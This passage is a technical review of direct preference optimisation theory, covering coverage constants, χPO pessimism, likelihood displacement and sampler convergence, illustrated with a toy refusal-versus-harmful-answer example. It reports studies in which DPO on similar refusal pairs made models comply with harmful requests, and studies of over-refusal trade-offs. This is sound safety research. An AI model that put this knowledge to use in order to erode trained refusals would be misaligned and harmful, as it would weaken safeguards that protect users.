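HyPO took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO, and online reinforcement learning still had a higher win rate. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward model may generalise better, an effect their theory doesn't capture.

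The experiment supports the claim that fresh samples reduce drift, but it included no harmful requests, and Song and colleagues warn that the method may not address toxic behaviour. Even the lowest divergence in the table, 27.1, is about 330 times the 0.082 nats that separated a model giving a harmful response once in a million times from one giving it once in a hundred. Most of that drift may be harmless rewording, but the average cannot distinguish rewording from a rise in harmful responses.

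### Covering the wanted policy and covering the unwanted response

The constant of 1,000 in the toy example comes from a policy that always gives the harmful answer. By contrast, the optimum π* gives A 1.07 times as often as the reference policy, and gives B and C less often, so the reference policy covers π* almost perfectly. In the proof for DPO, the large constant arises because the response y₂ is drawn from the trained policy. The pairs must therefore contain enough information about C to stop the trained policy from favouring it by mistake.

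Theorists call coverage of the optimal policy alone *single-policy* coverage (or concentrability). The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as substantially weaker than uniform coverage, which requires a dataset to cover nearly everything. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning the KL-penalised optimum offline when each prompt receives a single complete response.

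Learners with only single-policy coverage usually rely on *pessimism*, which means assuming the worst about responses with little data. A pessimistic learner only has to avoid favouring C without evidence, so it doesn't need to discover that C is harmful. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares pessimism with choosing whatever looks best, for a learner that picks one response per prompt. Pessimism is harder to implement but requires coverage of only the best policy, while choosing whatever looks best requires coverage of every policy that could look best under one of the learner's candidate reward functions.

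In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build pessimism into DPO with a one-line change. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so they add a χ² penalty, which depends on the ratio itself. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million harmful response 1% of the time, the χ² divergence is about 50 and the KL divergence is 0.082.

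In the toy example, with β = 0.5 and the same mistaken rewards as before, where C's reward is too high by 3.2, DPO's formula raises the probability of C to 7.5%, while χPO's raises it to 0.4%. When the rewards are correct, χPO leaves C at 0.03%, about twice the level at DPO's optimum, because it also limits some useful large changes in probability.

Huang and colleagues prove that with n pairs and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount of order √(C_π/n), where C_π is the average density ratio under the comparison policy. In the toy example, C_π is 1.04 for π*. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Their TL;DR experiments with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model fit the theory. After one pass through the data with β = 0.05, χPO and DPO had similar win rates, 56.5% and 55.8%. After four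 passes, χPO's win rate was 48.0% and DPO's was 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, the win rates were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty can ever be enough without added pessimism. Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage would not suffice for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but Wu and colleagues prove that it does, using the fitted rewards without adjustment. The results are compatible when β is taken into account. With rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs from the reference policy, the density ratio of every candidate policy is at most e^(1/β), so a large β provides the missing coverage. But at β = 0.05 that limit is nearly 500 million. Wu and colleagues also measure success by the KL-penalised objective, whereas Huang and colleagues measure it by reward alone, which requires a small β so that the penalty doesn't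 limit the reward the policy can achieve.

Coverage may also matter less as the number of labels grows. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) describes a two-stage sampling scheme that needs on the order of max(D²/β², 1/(βs)) labels, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the reference policy's coverage coefficient and s is the permitted shortfall. Coverage therefore sets a minimum number of labels but doesn't multiply the number needed to reduce the shortfall further. If D were 1,000 and β were 0.5, that minimum would be about four million labels.

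| Guarantee | What the reference policy must cover | Constant in the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (Song and colleagues) | Every policy, including one that always gives C | 1,000 |
| Online RL, bounded rewards (Song and colleagues) | Every policy within 2R′/β, including some that often give C | About 670 at β = 0.5 |
| χPO (Huang and colleagues) | The wanted policy | 1.04 |
| KL penalty, rewards from 0 to 1 (Wu and colleagues) | The wanted policy | About 1, but β must not be small |

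These guarantees limit the shortfall in average reward, with or without the penalty, but not the probability of C itself. In the toy example, a policy can be within 0.01 of the best possible value of J and still give the harmful answer 0.7% of the time, which is nearly 50 times the optimal policy's rate and seven times the rate before training.

### Features shared between responses

The constants so far are calculated as if C were unrelated to A and B. But in a neural network, when training changes an internal feature of one response, it also affects every other response that has that feature.

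*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage at the level of features. Each response has a vector of d features, φ(x,y), and a policy multiplies the reference probability of the response by exp(θ·φ(x,y)) before normalising, where θ is the vector of trained parameters. A sampler covers a policy with constant C_feat if, in every direction of the feature space, the variance of the features under the policy is at most C_feat times their variance under the sampler. Variance is the right measure because a preference pair gives information only about features in which its two responses differ. C_feat is never larger than the greatest density ratio of the policy to the sampler, and can be far smaller.

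Suppose the toy responses differ in a single feature, the amount of dangerous help they give, which is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The true reward is then 1 minus the feature. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has a density ratio of 500 at C, but the feature's variance under it is only about 11 times the variance under the reference policy. Any error on C must now be twice the error on B, and B is common, so comparisons between A and B also provide information about C. With an average squared error of 0.01, the error on C can reach about 0.6, down from 3.2, and the probability of C rises to only 0.05%.

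This is the best reason to think the density ratio exaggerates the problem, but it holds only if common responses vary in whatever makes C harmful. If C contains something that A and B never do, such as a working set of instructions, and the network represents this as a separate feature, the model can learn about it only from pairs that include C. In that case, the constant for the policy that gives A and C equally often rises from 11 to about 250.

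Kim and colleagues use features of this separate kind, one for each response, to prove a limit on offline learning. In the worst case, any method that learns from n pairs drawn from the reference policy leaves a divergence KL(π*‖π) of at least the order of C_feat/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller. Here C_feat is the worst coverage of π* by any policy within a fixed distance of π* in parameter space. Sampling new pairs from the policy as it improves can avoid this limit, because the policy's coverage of π* changes during training.

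Their result concerns coverage of the wanted policy, π*. Their measure of error, KL(π*‖π), averages over responses from π*, which almost never gives the harmful answer C. The policy that gives C 7.5% of the time therefore has a divergence of only 0.08 nats by this measure, compared with 0.39 when the average is over its own responses.

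## What happens to responses that appear in no pair

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. If training halves the probability of both responses, neither that difference nor the loss changes. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability they lose goes to responses outside the pair, and no term in the loss depends on which ones receive it.

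Suppose the pairs in the toy example contain only the refusal A and the vague answer B, and the policy is *tabular*, meaning that each response has its own parameter. A gradient step raises the preferred response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and does not change C's. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that a response absent from the pairs receives no preference signal.

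The probability of C still changes indirectly. In a small step of size s, the log-probability of every absent response changes by

s × [π(rejected) − π(preferred)],

so absent responses gain whenever the rejected response is currently the more probable of the two. If training fits the true reward difference between A and B, C falls from 0.001 to 0.00065. If the labels favoured B by the same margin, C would rise to 0.0014. How harmful C is makes no difference in either case.

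Song and colleagues trained a tabular policy over 500 responses on 10,000 pairs drawn from the first half. The average probability of responses in the other half rose, although their rewards could have been anything. Under plain gradient descent from equal probabilities, these absent responses would lose probability on average, so some other feature of the set-up must have caused the rise.

### When shared features carry the signal

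Features shared between responses can affect which responses gain the released probability. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose feature vectors are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(w·φ), where φ is the response's feature vector and w holds the trained weights. Each response starts with a probability of one third, and the pairs contain only y₁ and y₂.

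Let the true reward be 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The pairs show that y₂ is better than y₁ by 4.5. Going from y₁ to y₂ changes the features by (−½, ½), and so does going from y₂ to y₃. A policy that fits the gap between y₁ and y₂ must therefore also place y₃ above y₂ by 4.5. With β = 1, the probabilities become 0.01%, 1.1% and 98.9%. Both responses in the pairs lose nearly all their probability to y₃, the best response, which appears in no pair.

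(Song and colleagues print the reward weights in the opposite order, 10 and 1. That makes y₃ the worst response, and its probability then falls to 0.01%. The rise they describe requires the order used here, but the features give the right answer either way.)

The single-feature toy example, whose responses differ only in the amount of dangerous help, has the same structure. Training on pairs of A and B alone lowers the probability of C to 0.00014, its value at the optimum. But the result depends on which feature separates A from B. Suppose the labellers prefer A because it is clearer, and the network scores clarity as 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. Fitting the same preference would then raise the probability of C to 0.0029, nearly three times its starting value.

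Song and colleagues also ran a test with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The preference pairs were drawn from 50 of these responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the unseen best response. However, the true reward was an exact linear function of the policy's own features, which is the most favourable case for generalisation.

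### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for training that reduces the loss but lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

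If the pairs come from the reference policy, the average log-probability of preferred and rejected responses taken together cannot rise, because the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a stronger argument, that the preferred responses must themselves become less likely, but this requires the preferred responses by themselves to follow the reference distribution. Song and colleagues find it more realistic to assume that both responses in a pair do.

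Shared parameters can lower the probability of the preferred response even when there is only one pair, whereas in a tabular policy a small step on a single pair always raises it. Razin and colleagues trained models to agree or disagree with a statement in one token, and then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained most of it. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and within five steps the opposite answer, "Yes", had gained 0.40 on average. By step 25, however, variants of "no" had nearly all the probability.

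Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a model scores tokens. The model multiplies a vector for the context by a vector for each token, and a DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If each token's vector were a single number measuring how strongly the token denies the statement, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes", then preferring "No" to "Never" would give a difference of −1. The step would therefore favour tokens that deny less, and "Yes" would gain more than "No". When two responses are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the small difference that remains can favour a response with the opposite meaning.

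For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let s⁺ be the sum of the context vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and s⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

CHES = s⁺·s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖².

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability (displacement). Researchers tested this by training three models on sets of 512 pairs from five levels of the score. On UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

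### Pairs of refusals that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, which both models already did most of the time. They sampled two responses from each model to every request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a separate reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals.

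DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the 15% of requests held out from training. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this, because the training was meant only to teach refusal.

A variation on the toy example shows one way this could happen. It splits A into a firm refusal and a mild one, each with a probability of 0.45, so on-policy sampling gives a pair of refusals 81% of the time. The network scores firmness as 2 for the firm refusal, 1 for the mild one, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. If the labels favour the mild refusal, and training multiplies its odds against the firm one by 7.4, refusals fall from 90% to 65% and C rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. If the pair has only one label, further training would move more probability towards C.

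But a consistent preference for mild refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. Refusal rates also fell when they trained either only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals.

As a remedy, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because the original score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal, and training on them raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred responses, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less. The table gives the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability over the training sets. The "gold" pairs came from a varied set of models and had human labels.

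| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The preferred responses lost a great deal of probability even after filtering, yet the models refused more often. The size of this loss is therefore a poor measure of harm, which depends on which responses gain probability.

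The filter also needs mixed pairs, which are scarce when a model almost always refuses. Keeping up to 15% of the data worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more. They do not claim that preference training always has this effect, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

### Other explanations and changes to the loss

Other researchers blame rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a *squeezing effect*, a term from Ren and Sutherland. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one option raises the score of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability. In the toy example, a step of size 1 against C raises A's score by 0.9 and B's by 0.099. A rises from 90% to 95.3%, while B falls from 9.9% to 4.7%, although the step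 targeted C.

For single-token responses, the matching step in favour of the preferred response cancels this effect. Longer responses diverge after a few tokens, and the model then predicts the rest of each in a different context, so the cancellation is incomplete. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that, in models that handle both images and text, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the effect to explain unexpected behaviour in off-policy DPO, whose pairs do not come from the model being trained.

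This account and the one based on similarity apply to different data. On-policy pairs from a cautious model are often two similar refusals, whereas a harmful response brought in from elsewhere is more likely to be an improbable negative. Squeezing is less worrying in a cautious model, because its most probable response is a refusal. In a model that usually complies, lowering the probability of one harmful answer could raise that of another. This is consistent with a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which shows that a DPO step can move probability to other non-preferred responses, particularly those that were already likely.

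*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the logarithm in the loss, which magnifies changes in the rejected response's probability. Driving that probability to zero can minimise the loss whatever happens to the preferred response's probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* therefore weakens the gradient once a rejected response becomes very improbable.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, find a problem in the objective itself. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the pairs. Under that objective, moving probability to an absent response costs nothing. If r_max is the highest reward of any absent response, and some absent response keeps positive probability, the optimum for a response y in the pairs is

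π(y)/π_ref(y) = exp[(r(y) − r_max)/β − 1].

So if any absent response is at least as good as y, the probability of y falls to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. Since the data usually contains only two responses per prompt, a better one almost certainly exists outside it. However, the rewards come from a fitted reward model, which may score unseen responses incorrectly. The result also describes an optimum that training may not reach.

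Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which divides the implicit reward by π/π_ref. As a response loses probability, its effective β grows, which resists a further fall. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in four passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. The experiment did not test harmful requests.

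### Evidence on unseen harmful responses

If a network represents rare and common harmful responses in similar ways, training against the common ones should also make the rare ones less likely. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on safety data raised the share of safe responses on WildChat, a set of real user conversations, from 85.95% to 94.22%. On StrongREJECT, used there to test jailbreak resistance, the share rose only from 94.04% to 94.91%. The model also refused more harmless requests, which lowered its score on an over-refusal test from 91.84% to 80.67%. A general increase in refusals would produce the same pattern, so the gains don't prove that the model recognised new kinds of harm. But a general tendency to refuse might be enough to make a response like C less likely.

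*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, found a more selective effect. After DPO, models still refused every harmful test prompt, and false refusals of harmless prompts fell to 11%. But 94–95% of the refusals were of low quality, whereas 32% to 45% of responses to harmful prompts had been of medium or high quality before DPO. A test that only counted refusals would have missed this decline. The study attributes it to an objective that rewards responses for being better than the rejected one rather than for being fluent.

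*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a failure to generalise in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had given. With DPO, the model learned the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 17%. The developers blame the small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. A later attempt on a newer version used about 28,400 pairs from other sources and also failed to make the model safer, which suggests that more data alone was not enough.

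Harm can also generalise. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals made the models comply with requests that were not in the training data.

Test results also depend on how repeated responses are counted. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests that look harmless and exploit the models' access to software tools. Afterwards, the average refusal rate was 3.83 times the rate on the study's strictest measure. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from requests that a model refuses on one attempt and accepts on another.

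None of these tests could detect a change in a very rare response. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would usually not appear among 1,000 sampled responses. A direct test would withhold one kind of harmful response from the pairs and measure its probability before and after training, using large samples or importance sampling, but none of these experiments did this. The nearest evidence is the paraphrase experiment by Angell and colleagues, in which rewording a request made a safety-trained model far more likely to answer it harmfully.

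## How the choice of sampler sets the speed of convergence

Even when the preference pairs include a harmful response, its probability must fall before training ends. Shi and colleagues study how many gradient steps DPO needs to bring the implicit-reward error δ close to zero, and prove that the choice of sampler can change whether convergence is linear or quadratic. Under *linear convergence*, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, for example from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025. Under *quadratic convergence*, each step roughly squares the error, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001.

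### The idealised setting

The policy is tabular, with one parameter θ_y for each of n possible responses:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_{y′} exp(θ_{y′}).

Training starts from the reference policy, labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The gradient is also exact, meaning each step uses the true average over every possible pair and label instead of an estimate from a sample. Earlier theory on samplers was mostly about how much data a learner needs. That question doesn't arise with exact gradients, so the analysis covers only the speed of optimisation.

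Apart from a constant shared by all responses, one step changes the implicit reward of response y by

ηβ² Σ_{y′} w(y,y′) [σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(h(y,y′))].

Here η is the learning rate, h(y,y′) is the implicit-reward difference, and the bracket again compares the labellers' preferences with the policy's predictions. The weight w(y,y′) is π^s(y,y′), the pair's weight under the sampler, times a *sampling coefficient* α. Shi and colleagues introduce α to compare different samplers at the same learning rate, which they set to 1/(β²n).

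They compare three samplers, two of which mix two kinds of pair.

| Sampler | First response | Second response | Coefficient α |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Unif | Uniform | Uniform | 2n² |
| DPO-Mix-R, part 1 | Uniform | Uniform | n² |
| DPO-Mix-R, part 2 | Proportional to exp(r(y)) | Proportional to exp(−r(y)) | Σ exp(r(y) − r(y′)) |
| DPO-Mix-P, part 1 | Uniform | Uniform | n² |
| DPO-Mix-P, part 2 | Proportional to (π/π_ref)^β | Proportional to (π_ref/π)^β | Σ exp(h(y,y′)) |

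The sums run over all ordered pairs of responses. The second part of DPO-Mix-R pairs a response that probably has a high reward with one that probably has a low reward. With the toy rewards of 1 for the refusal A, 0.5 for the vague answer B and 0 for the harmful answer C, the first response is A 51% of the time and the second is C 51% of the time. The coefficients give this part 54% of the total weight.

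Nobody knows the true rewards during real training, so DPO-Mix-R is only a theoretical benchmark. DPO-Mix-P replaces each true reward with the policy's current implicit reward. Since (π/π_ref)^β is the exponential of the implicit reward, the two samplers have the same form.

### Why only squared errors remain

The mixed samplers correct for the curvature of the sigmoid function σ. Its slope, σ′, measures how much the labellers' preference changes for a small change in the reward difference. The slope is 0.25 when two responses have equal rewards and 0.197 when their rewards differ by 1. The same error in the implicit reward therefore produces a smaller training signal when one response is clearly better.

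A second-order expansion around the true reward difference shows this. For any pair,

σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(h(y,y′)) = σ′(r(y) − r(y′)) δ(y,y′) − ½σ″(ξ) δ(y,y′)²,

where ξ lies somewhere between the true and the implicit difference. The first term on the right is linear in the error, but its slope varies from pair to pair. DPO-Unif gives every pair a weight of 4, so a single learning rate removes a different fraction of the linear error for each pair.

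Suppose instead that the weight is 1/σ′(r(y) − r(y′)). The slope cancels, and the linear term for each pair becomes δ(y,y′) itself. To find the effect on the error between y and y′, subtract the step for y′ from the step for y. Each partner y″ then contributes

δ(y,y″) − δ(y′,y″) = δ(y,y′),

because any error in the partner's own implicit reward appears in both terms and drops out. There are n partners, and the learning rate divides their sum by n, so the step subtracts exactly the current error. Only the squared terms survive. The curvature σ″ is never larger than about 0.096 and the slope is at least 0.196 for rewards between 0 and 1, so the largest new error is at most half the square of the largest old one.

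DPO-Mix-P uses the slope at the current implicit difference rather than at the true difference. For a single pair, this is Newton's method, which solves an equation by following the slope at the current guess. It also converges quadratically once the guess is close enough.

The required weights explain why both samplers need two parts. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)σ(−z), so

1/σ′(z) = (1 + e^(−z))(1 + e^z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

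The sampler gives each pair the weight π^s1(y)π^s2(y′) + π^s1(y′)π^s2(y). If both distributions are uniform, this produces the constant 2, as 1 × 1 + 1 × 1. If one is proportional to exp(r) and the other to exp(−r), it produces the two exponentials, exp(z) + exp(−z), where z = r(y) − r(y′). The coefficients in the table undo the normalisation of each distribution, so that the constant and the exponentials add up in the right proportion.

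The resulting change in the pairs' weights is modest. In the toy example, the weight rises from 4 under uniform sampling to 4.26 for the pair A and B and to 5.09 for the pair A and C. For rewards between 0 and 1, no pair's weight rises by more than 27%.

### How fast the error falls

Shi and colleagues prove that after T steps, the error for any pair of responses is at most 0.588^T for DPO-Unif, 0.5^(2^T−1) for DPO-Mix-R and 0.611^(2^T−1) for DPO-Mix-P. At T = 5, these bounds are about 0.07, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁷.

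The toy example converges faster than the bounds require. The table gives the size of the error between A and C, which starts at 1.

| Steps | DPO-Unif | DPO-Mix-R | DPO-Mix-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0030 | 0.00055 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.00023 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

DPO-Mix-P and DPO-Unif take the same first step because every implicit reward starts at zero, which makes all the weights 4. DPO-Mix-R has the better guarantee, but it overshoots on the first step and stays behind DPO-Mix-P afterwards.

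These differences hardly affect the model's behaviour. After one step of uniform sampling, with β = 0.5, the probability of C is already 0.00016, compared with 0.00014 at the optimum. Later steps lower the probability of a harmful answer by a total of about 2 in 100,000.

The samplers differ more in speed when labellers agree more strongly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, labellers can prefer the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time, which seems low for a choice between a refusal and instructions for something dangerous. If they preferred the refusal 99% of the time, the reward difference would be 4.6. With only those two responses, uniform sampling would take about 60 steps to bring the error below 0.1, and DPO-Mix-P would take five. Uniform sampling is slower because the sigmoid is nearly flat at such large differences, so a fixed weight of 4 corrects the last part of the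 error very slowly.

However, the theorems don't cover this case. The argument for DPO-Mix-R works only if each squared error is smaller than the error before it, and its constants guarantee this only for reward ranges up to about 1.5. The comparison also assumes that all three samplers lead to the same policy, which requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For other preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that tabular DPO with a fixed sampler covering every response still has a single optimum. But a faster sampler might be approaching a different optimum from a slower one.

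### Why uniform sampling cannot catch up

An upper bound alone doesn't show that uniform sampling is slower, since a better proof might tighten the bound. Shi and colleagues therefore construct a case with three responses, whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, and a reference policy that gives them equal probability. They argue that DPO-Unif then converges no faster than linearly from starting points close enough to the optimum, for any β and any learning rate up to twice the one above.

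The three reward differences in this case are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the sigmoid has a different slope at each. Two independent errors describe the state of training, one for each gap between neighbouring rewards. Near the optimum, a step multiplies these two errors by a matrix, and the fraction of the error that survives depends on the matrix's two eigenvalues. A learning rate about 6% or 20% above the usual one would make one of them zero, but no learning rate makes both zero at once. From almost any starting point, some fraction of the error therefore survives each step. (The proof by Shi and colleagues treats both eigenvalues as non-zero and overlooks these two learning rates.)

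The unequal spacing is important. In the toy example, where the rewards are equally spaced, B's implicit reward stays halfway between those of A and C throughout training, so there is only one error to remove. A learning rate 19% higher would cancel the linear part of that error, and uniform sampling would then converge quadratically too. The lower bound shows that uniform sampling can be limited to linear convergence, but it doesn't rule out exceptions like this one.

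### Noisy gradients

Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of labelled pairs. Shi and colleagues model this by adding random noise to each step. Let the noise scale s (σ in their paper) be a bound on the typical random error that one step adds to an implicit reward. If s is below 1/576, the root-mean-square error for DPO-Mix-R and for a modified DPO-Mix-P falls to at most 14s after about log₂(1/s) steps. At the largest noise that the theorem allows, the error is at most 0.024 after nine steps.

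The modification is a rejection step. Noise can push two implicit rewards much further apart than any true rewards could be, and the weight 1/σ′ then grows exponentially. When the implicit difference ψ of a pair from the second part exceeds 1 in size, the sampler discards the pair with probability

1 − (e + e⁻¹)/(e^ψ + e^(−ψ)).

For a difference of 2, that probability is 59%. Discarding pairs at this rate keeps their weight at the level appropriate for a difference of 1, the largest difference the true rewards allow.

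With noise, the proof no longer guarantees quadratic convergence, only that the error halves at each step until it reaches the noise level. This is not much better than the factor of 0.588 per step for uniform sampling without noise. Shi and colleagues expect uniform sampling with noise to be unstable, because noise can push the policy into regions where the sigmoid is flat, but they have no matching theorem for this case and leave the lower bound as an open problem. The theory therefore does not prove that the samplers converge at different speeds once training uses real samples.

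The noise condition is also hard to meet. In the toy example, which has only three responses to compare, reducing the noise to 1/576 would take about 1.3 million labelled pairs per step. Smaller batches may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Simulations by Shi and colleagues offer some evidence about noisier training. Each simulated problem had 20 possible responses, with rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution and β set to 3. The researchers ran 100 steps with exact gradients and 3,000 with noisy ones, and tracked the total error over all pairs. With exact gradients, both mixed samplers reduced the error far faster than uniform sampling, until the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic stopped further progress. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers still did better than uniform sampling, but random variation kept the error from falling below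 a certain level.

These simulations probably favour the mixed samplers more than the theorems' setting would. The proofs assume rewards between 0 and 1, where the ideal weight is at most 1.27 times the weight for two equal rewards. The simulated rewards fall outside that range: among 20 rewards from a standard normal distribution, the best and the worst differ by about 3.7 on average. At that difference, the ideal weight is about 11 times the weight for two equal rewards, so a much larger correction is needed.

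Shi and colleagues also ran each part of the mixed samplers alone. The contrasting part contributed more than the uniform part but gave no stable advantage by itself. One likely reason is that, without the uniform part, it gives a pair the weight e^z + e^(−z). Over the theorems' range of rewards, this weight rises by 54% between the closest and the most distant pairs, twice the correct increase. Adding the constant from the uniform part makes the rise smaller.

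### Where rarity drops out

These rates do not depend on the reference policy's probabilities. Each step depends only on true reward differences, implicit-reward differences and the sampler, and none of the three samplers depends on how often the model writes a response. Uniform sampling, for example, draws C a third of the time. If the reference policy gave C a probability of one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, every number in the convergence table would stay the same.

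Ordinary sampling differs from the three samplers much more than they differ from each other. If the pairs come from the toy reference policy, with the learning rate and coefficient of DPO-Unif, the error between A and C takes roughly 700 steps to fall as far as it does in one step of uniform sampling. It would take even longer with pairs from the current policy.

Other work also suggests that a model does not always learn fastest from its own outputs. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) studies softmax policies that learn from their own reward-weighted responses, without preference pairs. It finds that they learn on two distinct time scales, and that sampling from a different policy can speed up learning under certain conditions. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses online DPO for a linear model with Gaussian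 responses, and finds that better responses in the data can speed convergence. This helps a model reach good responses sooner, but finding and suppressing a rare bad response is a different task.

Uniform sampling is impractical for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, nearly all of them meaningless strings. Even if 10²⁰⁰ of them were harmful answers, a uniform draw would produce one with probability 10⁻²⁷⁰. An exact gradient step would also have to cover around 10⁹⁴⁰ pairs.

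Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their small, finite setting "neglects the problem of exploration, which is critical for large response spaces". Their practical version replaces the uniform distribution with one close to the trained policy. If every pair's weight then also includes the factor π(y)π(y′), the linear part of the step for y is multiplied by π(y). This factor is 0.9 for A and 0.001 for C, so no single learning rate can cancel the linear error for both. The quadratic rate no longer follows, and convergence for C is again slow because C is rare.

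### Learning from features instead of responses

Shi and colleagues suggest a way to learn the optimal policy without sampling all of the huge number of responses. Suppose again that each response has a vector of d features, φ(y). If the policy is *log-linear*, meaning proportional to exp(θ·φ(y)), and the reward is ρ·φ(y) for some unknown vector ρ, the optimal parameters are θ_ref + ρ/β, where θ_ref holds the reference policy's parameters. A learner can find them from a small set of responses if the features of those responses span all d dimensions.

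This is a proposal for future work, without a theorem on speed, and the condition needs tightening. Preference labels depend only on differences between responses, so the differences in features must span the space. For example, the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, but comparing two responses with these features shows only whether the first feature is worth more than the second, not whether a response with both features is better than one with neither.

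As with feature coverage, comparing common responses is enough only if they share whatever makes C harmful. Otherwise, the small set must include C or another response with the same feature, and the learner first has to find one. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) also uses this kind of policy. In its setting, the learner gets a response's features only after sampling it, so a feature found only in rare responses is unavailable until the learner samples one of them.

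Later work on convergence with features has the same dependence. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) trains log-linear policies on their own samples, using a loss that fits implicit rewards directly to rewards instead of preference labels. The error in the parameters shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T steps, provided that the features vary in every direction under the policy. The gradient is

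2β² A(θ)(θ − θ*),

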